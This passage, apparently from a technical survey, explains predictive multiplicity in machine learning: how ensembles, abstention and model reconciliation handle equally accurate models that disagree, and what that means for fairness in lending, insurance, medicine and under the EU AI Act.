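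Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, propose a smaller ensemble whose members share one pretrained model. Each member learns only how strongly to weight the directions along which the model transforms its inputs. This adds less than 1% to the number of parameters, and Turkoglu and colleagues report results comparable to those of a full ensemble. However, because the members share a pretrained model, differences between them don't measure how much predictions would change if developers repeated the pretraining.

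### Withholding unstable predictions

Cooper and colleagues argue that a majority vote doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary decisions. If 101 models split 51 to 50, the ensemble gives the majority's label, but two more models could reverse it. They propose that the ensemble should *abstain*, or give no prediction, when its members agree too little. Their method has three steps:

1. Train 101 models, each on a random resample of the training data.
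2. For each new case, calculate the self-consistency of the 101 labels.
3. Give the majority label if self-consistency is at least 0.75, and abstain otherwise.

With 101 models, a self-consistency of 0.75 requires at least 87 to agree. Users can choose a different minimum.

An ensemble's decision can be stable even when the majority is narrow. If 52% of all possible models predict "yes", an ensemble of 10,000 would almost always predict "yes" too. Cooper and colleagues argue that such a decision can be reliable and still arbitrary, because the procedure produces one label only slightly more often than the other. A narrow majority is also hard to trust in practice, because the resamples all come from one training sample, and a new sample could easily move the vote from 52% to 48%.

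#### What abstaining achieves

On Old Adult, the income dataset, single random forests were wrong in 17% of cases. With abstention, the error rate was 8% on the cases that received a prediction and close to 40% on the others. Self-consistency therefore identified many of the cases the models were likely to get wrong, without using the outcomes of those cases.

The fall from 17% to 8% overstates the method's benefit because the remaining cases are easier. Among men, the error rate fell from 21.2% to 10.7%, but the ensemble abstained on 28.4% of them. If predictions for those men had been wrong 40% of the time, the total error rate would have been $0.716 \times 10.7\% + 0.284 \times 40\% \approx 19\%$. Combining the models would then account for only about two percentage points of the improvement, and abstaining on difficult cases would account for the rest.

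On COMPAS, the random forests abstained on about 54% of cases and were still wrong on almost a quarter of the rest. The abstention rate depends heavily on the kind of model. It was about 23% for logistic regression and 63% for single decision trees.

To reduce abstentions, Cooper and colleagues also replaced each of the 101 models with a bagged ensemble of 51, for a total of 5,151 models. The labels then varied less, and the random forests abstained on only about 11% of COMPAS cases. Their error rate on the remaining cases rose to 30–32%, still below the 36–37% for single forests.

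| Random forests | Abstentions, simple method | Abstentions, bagged members |
|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, women | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Old Adult, men | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| COMPAS, non-white people | 53.9% | 10.6% |
| COMPAS, white people | 53.6% | 10.8% |

#### What happens to the remaining cases

Someone still has to decide the cases on which the ensemble abstains. Cooper and colleagues suggest a decision process that doesn't use machine learning, and argue that abstaining more often for one group is better than giving that group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. Abstaining may help the group if a person reviews its cases carefully, but not if it leads to a long delay or an equally arbitrary human decision. On the Old Adult dataset, the ensemble would abstain for men more than twice as often as for women. An organisation that cannot review half its cases would have to accept a lower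 minimum for self-consistency.

Abstention also adds a threshold that a case can cross by chance. If 86% of all possible models agree about a person, an ensemble of 101 models will have about 87 matching votes on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Across repetitions, the person would get a prediction about half the time and an abstention the other half. Cooper and colleagues report that the self-consistency of their method is close to 1 for nearly all cases, but they treat an abstention as agreeing with either label, so their measure doesn't count switches between a prediction and an abstention. Training more models would make the vote more precise and reduce the problem, but it would take more computation.

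Finally, the method still gives a prediction when all the models make the same error. An organisation that needs probabilities also has to check the combined scores against outcomes, using only the cases where the ensemble doesn't abstain.

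## When two calibrated models disagree about one person, what should one believe?

The best estimate is how often the event occurs among people who get the same pair of predictions. This can differ from both predictions and need not be halfway between them. Estimating it requires outcomes for enough of these people. When too few outcomes are available, a large disagreement between the two models can still be used to find and correct errors in at least one of them.

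### What the second prediction adds

Take a person in the two-feature example who has feature A but not B. Someone who knows only that the A-model predicts 0.7 for this person should give the event a 70% probability, because it occurs in 70% of people with that score. Suppose they then learn that the B-model predicts 0.3 for the same person.

| A-model | B-model | How often the event occurs |
|---|---|---|
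| 0.7 | 0.7 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% |

They should now move to 50%. Their earlier belief was correct for someone who had seen only the first score. If the B-model had also predicted 0.7, they should have moved to 90%, which is higher than either prediction.

The answer is halfway between 0.7 and 0.3 only because A and B are equally informative. Suppose the second model instead predicts the overall rate, 0.5, for everyone. That model is also calibrated, but its prediction adds no information about this person, so the estimate should stay at 0.7. Averaging the two predictions would wrongly give 0.6.

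The two scores therefore aren't enough to decide what to believe without outcomes for people who got the same pair. With many models, such groups become very small, since even ten models that each give one of two scores can produce 1,024 combinations. One can then fit a simple rule to all the outcomes together. *Stacking*, a method that Eaton and colleagues analyse, fits a linear regression that predicts the outcome from the models' scores. In the example, the regression would add the two scores and subtract 0.5, which gives the correct frequency in all four rows.

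### From groups to individuals

The A-model and the B-model are each right about their own group, so their conflict is a case of the reference class problem from the second section. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives an example with the same structure. Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his probability of failing from the share of his other exams that he has failed, or from the share of other students who have failed statistics. If he has failed 10% of his other exams and 60% of other students have failed statistics (invented figures), the two estimates differ by 50 percentage points.

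Both estimates are defensible, but each leaves out something we know. A better estimate would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam. Dawid says a general method for doing this exists in principle, but it requires advanced mathematics and is hard to apply.

Dawid calls this approach *group to individual*, because it starts with frequencies in groups and applies them to a person. Its weakness is that the person's probability depends on which characteristics define the group. Dawid sees no clear reason why the frequency should stabilize as we add more characteristics, and little evidence that it does.

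The opposite approach, *individual to group*, starts with a probability for each person, obtained by any method, and tests these probabilities against outcomes in groups. It doesn't assume that each person has a true probability. Machine learning usually works this way, and the modeler then has to decide how many groups to test.

### When calibration forces agreement

Dawid describes a series of increasingly strict tests. Imagine a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain.

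- **Overall calibration** and **probability calibration** are the mean and moderate calibration described earlier. The forecaster passes both tests.
- **Subset calibration** compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain on subsets of days chosen without looking at the weather, such as every second day. The forecaster fails, because it rains on either all of those days or none of them.
- **Information-based calibration** allows any subset that one can pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

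The last test is so strict that any two sequences of forecasts that pass it must converge in the long run, as Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*. Suppose two forecasters use the same information, and one gives a chance of rain at least 0.1 higher than the other on infinitely many days. We can pick out those days in advance, since both forecasts follow from the information. To pass the test, both forecasters' average forecasts on those days must approach the actual frequency of rain, which is impossible if the averages always differ by at least 0.1.

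The theorem doesn't determine whether to believe the A-model or the B-model, because they use different information. The A-model is correct for every group defined by feature A alone, and the B-model for every group defined by feature B alone. Both models are wrong for some groups defined by both features. Among people with both features, for example, the event occurs in 90% of cases, but both models predict 0.7.

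Even with shared information, the result applies only in the limit. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of people wouldn't violate the standard, so the standard doesn't determine the probability for any particular person. Dawid adds that no forecasting system can meet the standard for every possible sequence of outcomes.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a version of calibration for limited data. It requires calibration within each group on a list chosen beforehand, such as men, women and each age group. Two multicalibrated models can still disagree. If A and B are equally common at every age and in both sexes, and predict the event equally well, the A-model and the B-model both pass these checks but give different predictions in half of all cases. The A-model would fail if the list included people with feature B, because it predicts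 0.5 on average for that group and the event occurs in 70% of its cases, but someone has to think of adding the group. As Roth and colleagues point out, only a list that included every possible kind of person would guarantee a unique answer, and checking it would take many examples of each kind.

### Using the disagreement as a test

Roth and colleagues' solution is to let the disagreement itself determine which groups to check. For two models, their method works as follows:

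1. Collect the cases on which the predictions differ by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be their share of all cases.
2. Split them into cases where the first model's prediction is higher and cases where the second model's is. At least one part must contain a share of $\alpha/2$ or more.
3. In that part, find how often the event occurs. The two models' average predictions differ by at least $\varepsilon$, so at least one of them is $\varepsilon/2$ or more away from the true frequency.
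4. Shift all of that model's predictions in the part by the same amount, so that their average matches the frequency.
5. Repeat until the models disagree on fewer cases than some chosen share.

The split in step 2 is essential. Over all the disputed cases in the two-feature example, each model predicts 0.5 on average and the event occurs in 50% of cases, so neither model appears to be wrong. We see the errors only when we separate the people with A from the people with B.

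Steps 2 and 3 give a lower bound. For at least one of the two parts and one of the two models,

$$\mu \cdot (\bar y - \bar f)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8},$$

where $\mu$ is the part's share of all cases, $\bar y$ the frequency of the event there and $\bar f$ the model's average prediction. The left-hand side is also exactly how much the correction in step 4 improves the model's Brier score. Since the score can't fall below zero, the process has to end.

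In the two-feature example, the models differ by 0.4 on half of all cases, so the bound is $0.5 \times 0.4^2/8 = 0.01$. A quarter of all cases have only feature A, and the A-model's prediction for them is 0.2 too high, which gives $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. The example meets the bound exactly, so no pair of models that disagree this much could be harder to prove wrong.

Correcting the A-model for these people changes its prediction from 0.7 to 0.5 and lowers its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. If we set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and allow up to 5% of cases to remain disputed, three more corrections bring the two models into agreement. Both then predict 0.7 for people with both features, 0.5 for people with one and 0.3 for people with neither, and each has a Brier score of 0.19.

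Roth and colleagues conclude that if two people accept the same data, their models can't be equally accurate and impossible to improve while still disagreeing substantially about many cases. They contrast this result, which requires only shared data, with a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which requires shared starting beliefs. Aumann showed that two people who start with the same beliefs and reason by the rules of probability must agree once each knows what the other now believes, knows that the other knows this too, and so on.

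### Agreement is not truth

The reconciled models in the example agree on everyone, but they are no longer calibrated. Their predictions equal the average of the original models' predictions, so they have the underconfidence described in the previous section. The original models agreed about people with both features and people with neither, so the method never checked those predictions.

If there are enough outcomes for each pair of scores, one can avoid this by correcting every pair separately. Roth and colleagues mention this variant, which would give the right answers of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. It makes the models *cross-calibrated*, meaning that each is calibrated even among cases with the same pair of scores.

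Roth and colleagues state that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. They imagine one world where the chance of rain is 50% every day, and another where God chose half of all days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the others. No amount of data on dates and rain could distinguish the two worlds. Two forecasters who always say 50% would agree and have no reason to change. But if a third forecaster then predicted new days more accurately, both would have to admit that their model was wrong.

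Eaton and colleagues give an example in which stacked models agree long before they are accurate. Suppose almost every model that a procedure can produce is useless, but a rare one is perfect. If two teams each stack only a few models, both will probably miss the perfect one, so their combined predictions will be similar but poor. The error stays high until they stack enough models to include the perfect one, and then it falls suddenly.

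#### How much data it takes

The method needs new outcomes that neither model saw in training. Roth and colleagues call the amount "remarkably small", mainly because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But their worst-case formula still requires about 250 million cases to be 95% sure that the models will differ by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of people.

Most of this comes from allowing for thousands of rounds of correction. If we stop after at most seven rounds, by the same reasoning we need only about 9,000 cases, provided the models agree by then. An easy dispute takes even fewer. With 100 new cases that have only feature A, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to reject both 0.7 and 0.3.

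#### A different kind of model

The corrected models in the example use both features, which the original procedure could not do. Roth and colleagues attribute conflicts between equally good models to such restrictions. Developers usually impose these restrictions to avoid fitting noise, but reconciliation avoids it by limiting the number of corrections.

That doesn't help an organisation that has to use a simple model, for example because it must explain its decisions. It could fit a simple model to the reconciled predictions, but the original problem can return. In the example, a one-question tree fitted to those predictions could again use either A or B and fit equally well.

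#### Those who remain in dispute

Suppose two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, but not for Kasey. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They reply that few people are in this position, so an organisation can give them more attention or the benefit of the doubt.

However, these few people may belong mostly to one group. Roth and colleagues show that the two models' average predictions for any group can differ by at most $\alpha/\mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the group's share of the population. With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.01, the limit is 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.21 for one that makes up 5%.

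They also propose a way for people to challenge a model after its release. The developer keeps a set of outcomes for this purpose, and anyone can name a group for which they think the predictions are wrong. If the group is large enough and the average prediction is far enough off, the developer corrects the model. Someone could use this process to get the 0.7 corrected for people with both features, even though no two models disagree about them. Because the checks include some random noise, the developer can reuse the same data for a very large number of challenges.

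### Reconciliation on real data

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the method 4,517 times on five datasets, including COMPAS and the Adult income data. They chose pairs of models with similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of cases. Some pairs were different kinds of model, while others were the same kind trained on separate records or features.

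Every run ended within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for an average of about 2,800. The models became more accurate, and in nearly all cases no disagreements remained. Behzad and colleagues describe this as complete agreement, but their measure counts only differences above 0.2. Predictions of 0.45 and 0.55 would count as agreement despite falling on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.5. They mention later work by Du and others that extends the method so that the models also recommend the same action.

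With more than two models, one can reconcile the first two, then reconcile the result with a third, and so on, but the final predictions depend on the order. On the Adult data, Behzad and colleagues got a final mean squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. The choice of order is still arbitrary, though it probably matters less than the choice between models. On the one task where they compared this method with plain averaging, averaging had a much lower error, but reconciliation was far more robust when they replaced some of the models with random predictions.

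Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tested three ways of reducing conflict among 25 good models of different kinds:

- **Outlier correction** looks for cases whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction. It reverses that outcome in the training data, and the models are then trained again.
- **Local patching** finds past cases similar to a new one. If a model's errors on them are mostly in one direction, it shifts the model's prediction the other way.
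- **Pairwise reconciliation** adapts Roth and colleagues' method. It starts with the pairs that disagree most and moves the worse model's predictions partly towards the outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models. It keeps a change only if the Brier score improves on held-out cases.

The table shows the results for two of these methods. The disagreement rate here is the share of cases where two models' predictions differ by more than 0.05, and the accuracy figures are relative to plain averaging.

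| Dataset | Disagreement, reconciliation | Accuracy, reconciliation | Disagreement, patching | Accuracy, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −99.7% | +0.3% | −40.0% | −0.5% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | −99.8% | −0.7% | −18.9% | −1.8% |
| Folk Mobility (moving house) | −90.5% | +1.0% | −20.8% | −0.8% |
| Folk Travel (commuting time) | −96.1% | +2.6% | −21.9% | −4.2% |

Reconciliation almost eliminated disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. Part of this drop in disagreement follows from the design, since each correction pulls a model towards the group's average. Outlier correction alone did not reliably reduce disagreement, and adding it to reconciliation shrank the reduction to 57–67%.

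Haghighat and colleagues note that reconciliation can't correct errors that all the models share, and recommend combining it with local patching. Their reasoning is sound, as the people with both features show, but their evidence that patching helps is weak. They measured the average absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes of 30 similar cases, each of which was 0 or 1. Overconfident predictions can score better on this measure than accurate ones. If the event occurs in 70% of similar cases, a prediction of 0.7 has an average error of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has an average error of 0.30. On the Adult data, a simple majority vote, whose scores tend to be extreme, reduced this error by 24% relative to plain averaging, while patching reduced it by 14%.

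### How easily new evidence would change the belief

Two people can assign the same 50% probability based on different amounts of evidence. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In the two-feature example, learning that a person with A lacks B changes the probability from 0.7 to 0.5, which makes the outcome harder to predict even though the estimate is now based on more evidence.

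The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a related measure in *Causal Necessity* (1980). The *resilience* of a probability is 1 minus the most it could change if we learned one or more of a chosen set of possible facts that leave the outcome open. Here the facts are whether the person has A and whether they have B.

| What one knows | Probability | After learning the rest | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
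| Neither feature | 0.5 | between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Has A | 0.7 | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Has A, lacks B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same probability, but only the first would change with more facts about the person. The last row's resilience of 1 holds only for the chosen facts. Dawid similarly argues that a valid probability is always relative to the information used. He suggests that one may deliberately use less information than one has, because predictions from a few characteristics, though less precise, are easier to check.

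### Is another training run new evidence?

Stability under retraining resembles resilience, since both concern how much a probability would move if something changed. The resemblance is closest when the training data change, because more records give an estimate more weight in Keynes's sense and usually make it vary less from one sample to the next.

In other cases, stability and resilience differ. A procedure that always uses feature A predicts 0.7 for our person in every run, so the prediction is stable, but its resilience is only 0.8 because learning about feature B would change it to 0.5. The original procedure picks a feature at random, so the score is 0.7 in some runs and 0.3 in others, even though the probability given both features is 0.5 and has a resilience of 1.

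A new seed is not a fact about the person. Someone who could already make full use of the person's record would learn nothing from another run. Another run can inform people who see only the scores, if it uses part of the record that the first run ignored. Its value depends on how the procedure works. Suppose two runs both predict 0.7 for someone:

- If both runs used the same feature, the probability is still 0.7.
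- If they used different features, it is 0.9.
- If we know only that each run picked its feature at random, it is about 0.77.

Reconciling two runs does not make the procedure stable either. In half of all pairs, both runs use the same feature, so they agree from the start and the method changes nothing. For a person with only feature A, the reconciled prediction is 0.7 for a quarter of pairs, 0.3 for another quarter and 0.5 for the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for a single run. Two teams with different reconciled models could reconcile again, but only if they knew about each other's models.

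More runs help only if they can differ in a relevant way, such as in which feature they use. If ten runs each pick one of two features at random and all predict 0.7, the person almost certainly has both features, so the probability is close to 0.9.

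## Which decisions need calibration, and which need stability?

An organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions mainly needs calibrated probabilities, because its results depend on totals. A person affected by just one of those decisions also benefits from stability, because otherwise the outcome may depend on chance in training. Instability doesn't affect a decision if every plausible prediction leads to the same action.

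### Thousands of policies and one refusal

Suppose an insurer sets its prices with a model from the two-feature example. The event is now a claim that costs 1,000 euros, and each customer pays the predicted probability times 1,000.

| Type of customer | Average cost of claims | Price, A-model | Price, B-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| A only | 500 | 700 | 300 |
| B only | 500 | 300 | 700 |
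| Neither | 100 | 300 | 300 |

With 10,000 customers spread evenly over the four types, the insurer collects 5 million euros under either model, which matches the expected claims. A customer with only feature A pays 200 euros too much or too little, depending on the seed, but these errors cancel out in the insurer's total.

The errors stop cancelling if customers can compare prices. Suppose a rival uses the B-model and customers choose the cheaper insurer, splitting evenly when prices are equal. Customers with only feature B go to the insurer with the A-model, and customers with only feature A go to its rival. At both insurers, the average customer then pays 400 and costs 500. Each model was calibrated for the whole market, but each insurer now attracts the customers it undercharges. Even an organisation that cares only about totals may therefore need to know which cases its model gets wrong.

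Now suppose the event is that an applicant repays a loan, and a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Whichever model it uses, the lender approves 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, and about 3,500 of those repay. It always approves applicants with both features and always rejects those with neither. The other 5,000 applicants have only one feature, and whether they get a loan depends on the seed. With one seed, the lender approves the 2,500 who have only feature A, and with another, it approves the 2,500 who have only feature B.

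### The best rule for someone who sees only the score

Let $a$ be the cost of a false alarm and $m$ the cost of a miss. Among cases with a calibrated score $q$, answering "yes" costs $(1-q)a$ on average, and answering "no" costs $qm$. "Yes" is therefore the better answer when $q$ is above

$$t = \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

Someone who sees only the score can't distinguish between cases with the same score, so no other rule based on the score has a lower average loss. This holds for both the A-model and the B-model.

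A person with more information than the models can make better decisions. At the earlier threshold of 0.8, where a false alarm costs 4 and a miss costs 1, both models answer "no" for everyone, at an average cost of 0.5. Someone who knew both features would answer "yes" for people who have both, which would lower the average cost to 0.375.

For a case with true frequency η, the expected costs of the two answers differ by

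$$(a+m)\,\lvert \eta - t\rvert.$$

In the loan example, η and the threshold $t$ are both 0.5 for the 5,000 people in the middle, so the lender loses nothing whichever of them it refuses. More generally, if a procedure's predictions stay close to η, its labels change mainly for people near the threshold, where a wrong decision harms the organisation least. But each applicant stands to lose the whole loan, so instability that is negligible to the lender can still be serious for them.

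Instability also costs the lender money when the predictions are noisy. If an applicant has a 90% chance of repaying but half of all training runs would lead to a refusal, the lender has an even chance of turning away a good customer.

### Is an unstable decision unfair?

Jordan (2023) called variation between runs "harmless and inevitable" in *Calibrated Chaos*, the first version of the CIFAR-10 paper discussed earlier. The variation is harmless in that fully trained networks have almost the same overall accuracy. It is inevitable because runs with calibrated votes must sometimes disagree if they make any mistakes.

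The argument works well for sorting photographs, where one run's extra mistakes are as bad as another's. But it concerns average quality, and Jordan adds that runs differ significantly on unfamiliar kinds of data. Variation also depends on developers' choices. Jordan trained some networks without random alterations of the pictures and others with only a fifth of the data. Both procedures reached about 87.5% accuracy, but the variance in accuracy between runs was more than 3.5 times as large for the networks trained without alterations.

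Cooper and colleagues argue that if a training procedure's runs split evenly over a single defendant, the procedure doesn't provide enough confidence to justify either decision. The loan example supports this position. A lender with the B-model could tell an applicant, "We refused you because you lack feature B." With another seed, the lender would have approved the same applicant for having feature A, and its overall results would have been just as good. The stated reason is true of the model, but it doesn't explain why the lender used that model.

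*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a growing literature that treats arbitrary model scores as a problem of legitimacy, because an organisation can't easily justify a decision that depends on which of several equally defensible models it uses. The paper adds that this literature has little evidence on whether arbitrary scores lead to arbitrary decisions. A human reviewer may override the score.

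Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one. They reach this view by asking what "arbitrary" could mean:

- **Unpredictable.** Applicants would like to be able to plan, but they have no general right to a predictable lender.
- **Not bound by rules.** An algorithm does follow rules.
- **Not in the interest of the public or the applicant.** A lender may have a duty to serve these interests, but then the wrong lies in breaking that duty, whether or not the decision was arbitrary.
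- **Not in the decision-maker's own interest.** Creel and Hellman think this comes closest to what people mean when they complain. To show it, an applicant needs more than one mistaken refusal. Some other method would have to serve the lender better over many cases.

By the last definition, the lender in the example doesn't act arbitrarily, because even a model that used both features would be wrong 30% of the time. Cooper and colleagues would call the same refusals arbitrary because another run would have reversed them. Both descriptions are correct. The dispute is over whether an applicant can demand a reason for being treated differently from someone with the same chance of repaying. People with only feature A have exactly the same chance as people with only feature B, but only one of the groups gets loans.

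A lender could partly answer this complaint by choosing its model for a reason instead of leaving the choice to the seed. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) looks for ways to use this freedom to choose while addressing the difficulty of justifying the choice. The choice may also matter legally in the United States, where an organisation may have to justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group under the doctrine of disparate impact. Upturn's *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that a lender can hardly call its model necessary if it could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one that did less harm to the group. It proposes a legal duty to search for such models.

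### When every lender uses the same model

Organisations can make their decisions consistent by all using the same model, but then they all make the same errors. Suppose an applicant with only feature A applies to ten lenders. If each lender trains its own model, the chance that all ten refuse is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in two. The applicant gets five approvals on average in both cases, but with a shared model they get either ten or none.

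Creel and Hellman consider systematic exclusion the real moral problem. A hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does little harm because applicants can go elsewhere, but a single program that screens applicants for a whole industry can reject the same person everywhere. They note that over a third of the 100 largest US companies used the same screening product, HireVue. They therefore recommend making decisions less uniform across a sector, for example by adding randomness to the algorithm.

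Shared models can also harm the organisations that use them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group of decision-makers can make worse decisions overall by adopting one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. For instance, if firms share a hiring algorithm that underrates a good candidate, they would all overlook that candidate, while separate evaluations would give the candidate several chances.

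*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms through a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. One clear advantage of a shared model is that a single correction reaches everyone who uses it.

Training separate models helps only people whose results vary between runs. In the example, all ten lenders would refuse everyone with neither feature, including the 10% who would have repaid. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls such uniform results *outcome homogenization* and measures it by how often every system fails the same person. Universal rejection can be justified, the paper adds, as with would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), outcomes can become homogeneous even when different algorithms share only some components. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025)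 argue that many equally good models may not make outcomes less uniform in practice.

The title of Gur-Arieh and Lee's 2025 paper, *Consistently arbitrary or arbitrarily consistent*, refers to the tension between the two problems. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* for the point that varied outcomes can promote diversity, though developers still have to choose their models carefully.

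The random seed determines the outcome for all borderline applicants at once, so all 2,500 people with only feature B are refused, and the same model would refuse them again if they reapplied. If feature B is common in one ethnic group, the seed affects that group as a whole. A separate lottery for each borderline applicant would instead approve about half of the people with only feature A and half of those with only feature B, without reducing accuracy.

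### What the public prefers

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 people in the United States. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. Participants rated how fair that use was on a seven-point scale, learned that a second, equally good model would decide some cases differently, and then rated it again.

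Overall, the ratings didn't change significantly. Ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points, and ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. According to the paper's summary, respondents saw a threat to the fairness of outcomes, which is strong wording for a drop of 2% of the scale's range.

Participants had much clearer views on what to do when two models disagree. They chose between randomly paired options, some of which carried a small extra cost, and picked a human expert 79.5% of the time it was offered but a random choice only 27.9% of the time. They also tended to reject the usual practice of keeping the original model, though they usually preferred it to a random choice. Meyer and colleagues point out that keeping the original model and choosing at random are mathematically equivalent for someone who meets the system only once.

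The scenarios were hypothetical, and no participant was told that the models disagreed about their own case. Participants' preference for human experts doesn't show that experts would decide more consistently. Meyer and colleagues suggest first using better models to reduce the number of disputed cases, since experts can't review a large share of all decisions.

### Population benefit and individual care

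Medicine has both kinds of decision. Riley and colleagues give the example of prescribing statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to everyone whose predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. This policy may reduce disease in the whole population even if some people's predictions are unstable. To check, researchers can compare the *net benefit* of retrained models:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

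where $n$ is the number of people and $t$ the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, both the A-model and the B-model have a net benefit of $0.35 - 0.15 = 0.20$. A health service could use either one, although they would treat different people.

Riley and colleagues accept this argument for populations but still want stable individual predictions, because most consultations aim to help one patient. Their clearest example is injury prediction in elite sport, where a team wants to protect each player and has little interest in the average. A doctor may also tell a patient the predicted risk, and the patient may use it in decisions the developers never considered. The predicted risk then has to be stable, even if retraining the model would not change the recommended treatment.

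### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The requirements that matter here are brief:

- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, without clearly defining accuracy.
- **Article 11 and Annex IV** require technical documentation that covers the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", as well as the overall level expected.
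- **Article 13** requires instructions that describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for such persons or groups.

The Act doesn't mention *predictive multiplicity*, where equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the assessment should still include it. In their view, if equally accurate models disagree about a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person, so the amount of disagreement measures how well a model performs for that individual.

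Their legal reading is open to question. They say the Act requires performance reports for specific individuals, but their quotations leave out the words "or groups of persons". A provider could argue that accuracy figures for women, men and different age groups are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify how to choose the individuals. Much will depend on technical standards, which were behind schedule when they wrote.

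#### The proposed measure

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose training many models with different settings, seeds and training data, and keeping those whose accuracy is close to the best. If $n_1$ of these models answer "yes" for a person and $n_0$ answer "no", the person's *conflict ratio* is

$$\frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{n_1+n_0}.$$

The conflict ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The *δ-ambiguity* is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen limit δ. The system's provider would give its customers a tool to calculate the ratio for every person they assess, and the customers would involve a human in high-conflict cases. Frohnapfel and colleagues say this last step goes beyond current law.

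The method can work with fairly few models if the training data vary. In a simulation where the classes overlapped completely for half of the cases, 200 models trained on random resamples revealed most of the conflict, while 10,000 models trained on the same data left much of it undetected. With decision trees on COMPAS, 500 models revealed some conflict for 48% of cases, compared with 52% for the complete set of more than two million good trees.

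However, these experiments treated models as comparable if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. On one employment dataset, the best model was 77.6% accurate, so a model with only 68% accuracy could still qualify. Some of the measured conflict may therefore come from less accurate models, and that conflict would not support a complaint that an equally good model would have decided otherwise.

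A low conflict ratio also doesn't show that a prediction is accurate, because the models may all make the same error. The ratio can identify some people for whom a model is unreliable, but assessing accuracy also requires data on outcomes.

### What to measure and report

What a developer should report depends on how people will use the predictions.

| Use | What matters | What to report |
|---|---|---|
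| Setting prices or budgets for many cases | Correct totals | Calibration and Brier score in the population where the model will be used |
| Treating everyone above a threshold | Benefit to the population | Net benefit, and how much it varies between retrained models |
| Advising one person | The person's own risk | Calibration, and the range of predictions for that person |
| Granting or refusing something | The decision and its justification | Conflict ratio or self-consistency, the share of disputed cases in each group, and how the organisation decides them |
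| Using one model across a sector | Access to alternatives | The share of people whom every organisation refuses |

For medical models, Riley and colleagues recommend drawing at least 200 bootstrap samples and repeating every step of the original procedure on each one, including the choice of predictors and the treatment of missing data. They also recommend reporting the average prediction error, plotting how each person's predictions vary, and checking whether some groups have less stable predictions than others. They would choose the more stable of two models that perform equally well.

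Meyer and colleagues suggest that a model's documentation should state what share of test cases could get a different prediction from an equally good model. Software for training models could calculate this automatically. Where people make the final decision, an organisation can also test how much the choice of model affects their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a test used in college admissions, in which reviewers saw scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random.

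Most large language models are too expensive to train two hundred times. Their developers can still rerun the cheaper stages of training a few times and report how many runs they compared and what they kept the same across runs.

Developers can skip much of this work if only a large change in the predictions would affect the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a patient whose plausible predictions range from 0.3 to 1. If doctors start treatment at a risk of 0.05 or 0.1, all of these predictions lead to treatment. The instability would matter if the same score also determined who gets a risky operation, with a threshold of 0.6.

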